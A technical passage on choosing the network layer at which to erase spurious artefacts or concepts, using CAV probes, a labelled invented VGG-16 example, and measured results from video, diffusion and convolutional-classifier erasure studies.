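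The last test is to train a new probe for the artefact at a later layer, because the network may now encode the artefact in a different direction, which the original probe could miss. This may have happened in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, where Danek and Ramaswamy divided VGG-16's activations at conv4_3 into four subspaces and identified one that responded to watermarks. They blocked that subspace while choosing which filters to delete, then lifted the block and retrained the network.

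This worked for a network that distinguished cartons from dugongs, which became better at recognising dugongs with a watermark than a network pruned in the ordinary way. The method made little difference on the corresponding images for crates and packets, which look more alike. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that the network may have re-encoded the watermark in other subspaces during retraining. They could have tested this with a new probe.

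The fresh probe matters only if the goal is to erase the artefact, and not just to stop the network from using it.

Small differences between layers may be due to chance. An accuracy of 80% on 100 images in the worst group has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Two images per group, as in some of Delzer and Bender's tasks, are far too few to choose a layer. Even with enough images, the chosen layer needs a test on new ones, because the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

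### An invented example

Suppose a VGG-16 relies on two artefacts, a watermark always in the same corner and a mannequin head that appears in different places. Before correction, its accuracy is 90% on clean images and 55% in the worst group for each artefact. All numbers in this example are fictional. The first table covers the checks on the direction, and its last column gives the share of the classifier's map that lies on the artefact.

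| Artefact | Layer | Accuracy on new images | Similarity between CAVs | Map on the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | conv2_2 | 93% | 0.91 | 84% |
| Watermark | conv4_3 | 97% | 0.90 | 70% |
| Watermark | conv5_3 | 99% | 0.88 | 41% |
| Mannequin head | conv2_2 | 64% | 0.31 | 17% |
| Mannequin head | conv4_3 | 88% | 0.80 | 62% |
| Mannequin head | conv5_3 | 94% | 0.86 | 66% |

The engineer rules out conv2_2 for removing the mannequin head because the layer's 14-pixel window is too small for a head that moves, and its CAVs disagree with one another. The second table shows the results of removal at the other layers. The fresh probe is at the penultimate layer, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

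| Artefact | Layer | Worst group | Clean images | Average drop for related concepts | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | conv2_2 | 84% | 89% | 1 point | 57% |
| Watermark | conv4_3 | 80% | 88% | 3 points | 60% |
| Watermark | conv5_3 | 67% | 79% | 12 points | 54% |
| Mannequin head | conv4_3 | 73% | 87% | 5 points | 68% |
| Mannequin head | conv5_3 | 80% | 88% | 4 points | 58% |

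The best layer for the watermark is conv2_2, although the classifier separated the images best at conv5_3. At conv5_3, most of the map lay outside the watermark, so the direction probably included cardboard, and removing that direction damaged related concepts. Using the fresh probe alone would also have led to choosing conv5_3, because removing useful features along with the watermark still removes the watermark. For the mannequin head, conv5_3 is best on every measure.

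If the watermark moved around the picture, its strokes would be just as simple, but conv2_2 would probably be a poor choice.

### A measured case from a video model

In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared separation and removal in Wan2.2, a model that generates videos from written prompts. They removed concepts, including nudity, by changing the model's text encoder, a transformer with 24 blocks that converts the prompt into activations. The table shows, for each block, how often a linear probe misclassified prompts, how many video frames still contained nudity after removal there, and how closely the videos matched their prompts.

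| Block | Probe error | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 14 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 16 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 18.5 |

(The table omits block 18, for which the paper reports 32.9% of frames in one comparison and about 11% in others.)

The probe did better at block 20 than at block 14, but removal at block 14 left far less nudity. The most separable layer was therefore not the best for suppressing the concept. However, removal at the earlier blocks also made the videos match their prompts much less closely, so no block was best for both suppression and prompt matching. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable when the prompts ask for nudity, but removal at block 16 also made the pictures look worse, so it must have damaged other content.

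### Learning the layer automatically

Trying every block takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues also developed CLEAR, a method that learns which block to remove a concept from. It gives every block a weight and trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations. The weights start equal, and a procedure called Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates them on one block while letting gradient descent adjust them.

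The search compares prompts that differ only in the target concept. Features that are active without the concept count as shared, and the others count as specific to it. The weights move towards blocks where this quantity is low:

log(1 + shared activity / specific activity)

With a shared activity of 2 and a specific activity of 8, the result is 0.22. If the two activities are equal, the result is 0.69. The search also accounts for how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The table compares the block the search selected with the best block the researchers found by trial. Each percentage is the share of frames that still contained the concept.

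| Concept | No removal | Block selected by CLEAR | Best block by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer spaniel | 23.6% | Block 2: 4.8% | Block 12: 0.0% |
| Parachute | 89.6% | Block 6: 18.4% | Block 8: 15.8% |
| Nudity | 67.3% | Block 18: 10.9% | Block 16: 4.2% |

CLEAR never selected the block with the strongest removal, but it came fairly close each time and needed one training run instead of 24. For nudity, the block it selected also gave much better image quality than block 16.

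When nudity was removed at CLEAR's two highest-weighted blocks, it remained in 14% to 30% of frames, compared with 11% when only the first of them was used. This is weak evidence against correcting several layers, because the autoencoder had adapted to the first block and may not have suited the other.

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a layer by its attention, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each layer's score is the amount of attention linking a sensitive word to the noun it describes, minus the change in attention elsewhere in the prompt when a harmless version replaces the sensitive one. The layer with the highest score should respond to the sensitive word without disturbing the rest of the prompt.

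Layer 10 had the highest score. On a standard set of prompts, a nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts without removal, 5 after removal at layer 10, 17 at layer 9 and 24 at layer 3. The layer with the highest score was therefore the best of the three, but layer 9 had almost the same score and left over three times as many detections. Removal at any of these layers eliminated over 96% of the original detections, so choosing among them made less difference than removing the concept at all.

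The attention score cannot be used on an ordinary convolutional classifier, which has no words and no attention. CLEAR would also need changes, because it uses one autoencoder for the whole text encoder. It can do this because every block has activations of the same size, whereas the layers of VGG-16 differ in size. These studies also do not deal with an artefact that moves around a picture, since they remove concepts from text.

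Shi and colleagues' measure of side effects is easier to reuse. They switch off the features linked to the target concept and record how much the other features change. An engineer could do this at several layers of an image classifier and prefer the layer with the smallest changes. Shi and colleagues also protect the features that change most by making the removal direction perpendicular to them. In the earlier cardboard example, protecting the first activation would change the direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), so the removal would no longer weaken the cardboard texture. But any effect of the watermark on that activation would also remain.

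### A score for convolutional classifiers

The closest equivalent for convolutional classifiers comes from Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. Their method edits the weights of one layer so that it responds to an image with an artefact as it would to the clean version. The edit is designed to leave the layer's other responses mostly unchanged. To choose the layer, they calculate how much each activation contributes to the change in the class score when the artefact disappears:

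contribution = (clean activation − activation with the artefact) × average gradient

The gradient is averaged over images blended between the two versions. Suppose an activation falls from 3 to 1 when a watermark is removed, and the average gradient is −0.5. The contribution is (1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1, so the watermark had lowered the score by 1 through this activation.

The contributions in every layer add up to the full change in the class score, so the layers cannot be ranked by their totals. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the contributions with the direction in which the edit would change each layer's weights. The result estimates how much a small edit to that layer would help, and they choose the layer where it is largest.

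The score was tested on 12 networks with artificial triggers or other artefacts by editing each layer separately and ranking the results. It identified the best layer in nine networks (four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s), whereas guessing would have been right for about one. The best layer varied between tasks and datasets, so no fixed choice would have worked for all of them.

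Choosing the layer this way also worked better than always editing the last convolutional layer. On Waterbirds, editing the last convolutional layer raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 66.8%, while editing the chosen layer raised it to 69.2%. On skin photographs, coloured patches had made the network 26 percentage points more accurate on harmless lesions. Editing the last convolutional layer reduced this gap to 4.5 points, and editing the chosen layer reduced it to 1.5. However, the method selects a layer again after each round of editing and can change several layers, which may account for part of its advantage.

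On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached only 63.6% in this study, far less than Kirichenko and colleagues reported with a larger network, so the gain might be smaller with better training.

The method needs an artefact-free version of each image it uses, though a single pair was often enough. Making these pairs is practical for a watermark that an engineer can paste on, but harder for a mannequin head that covers part of a garment. The score predicts the effect of editing weights, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it finds the best layer for projecting out a CAV. An engineer could use the score to decide which shortlisted layers to try first for projection.
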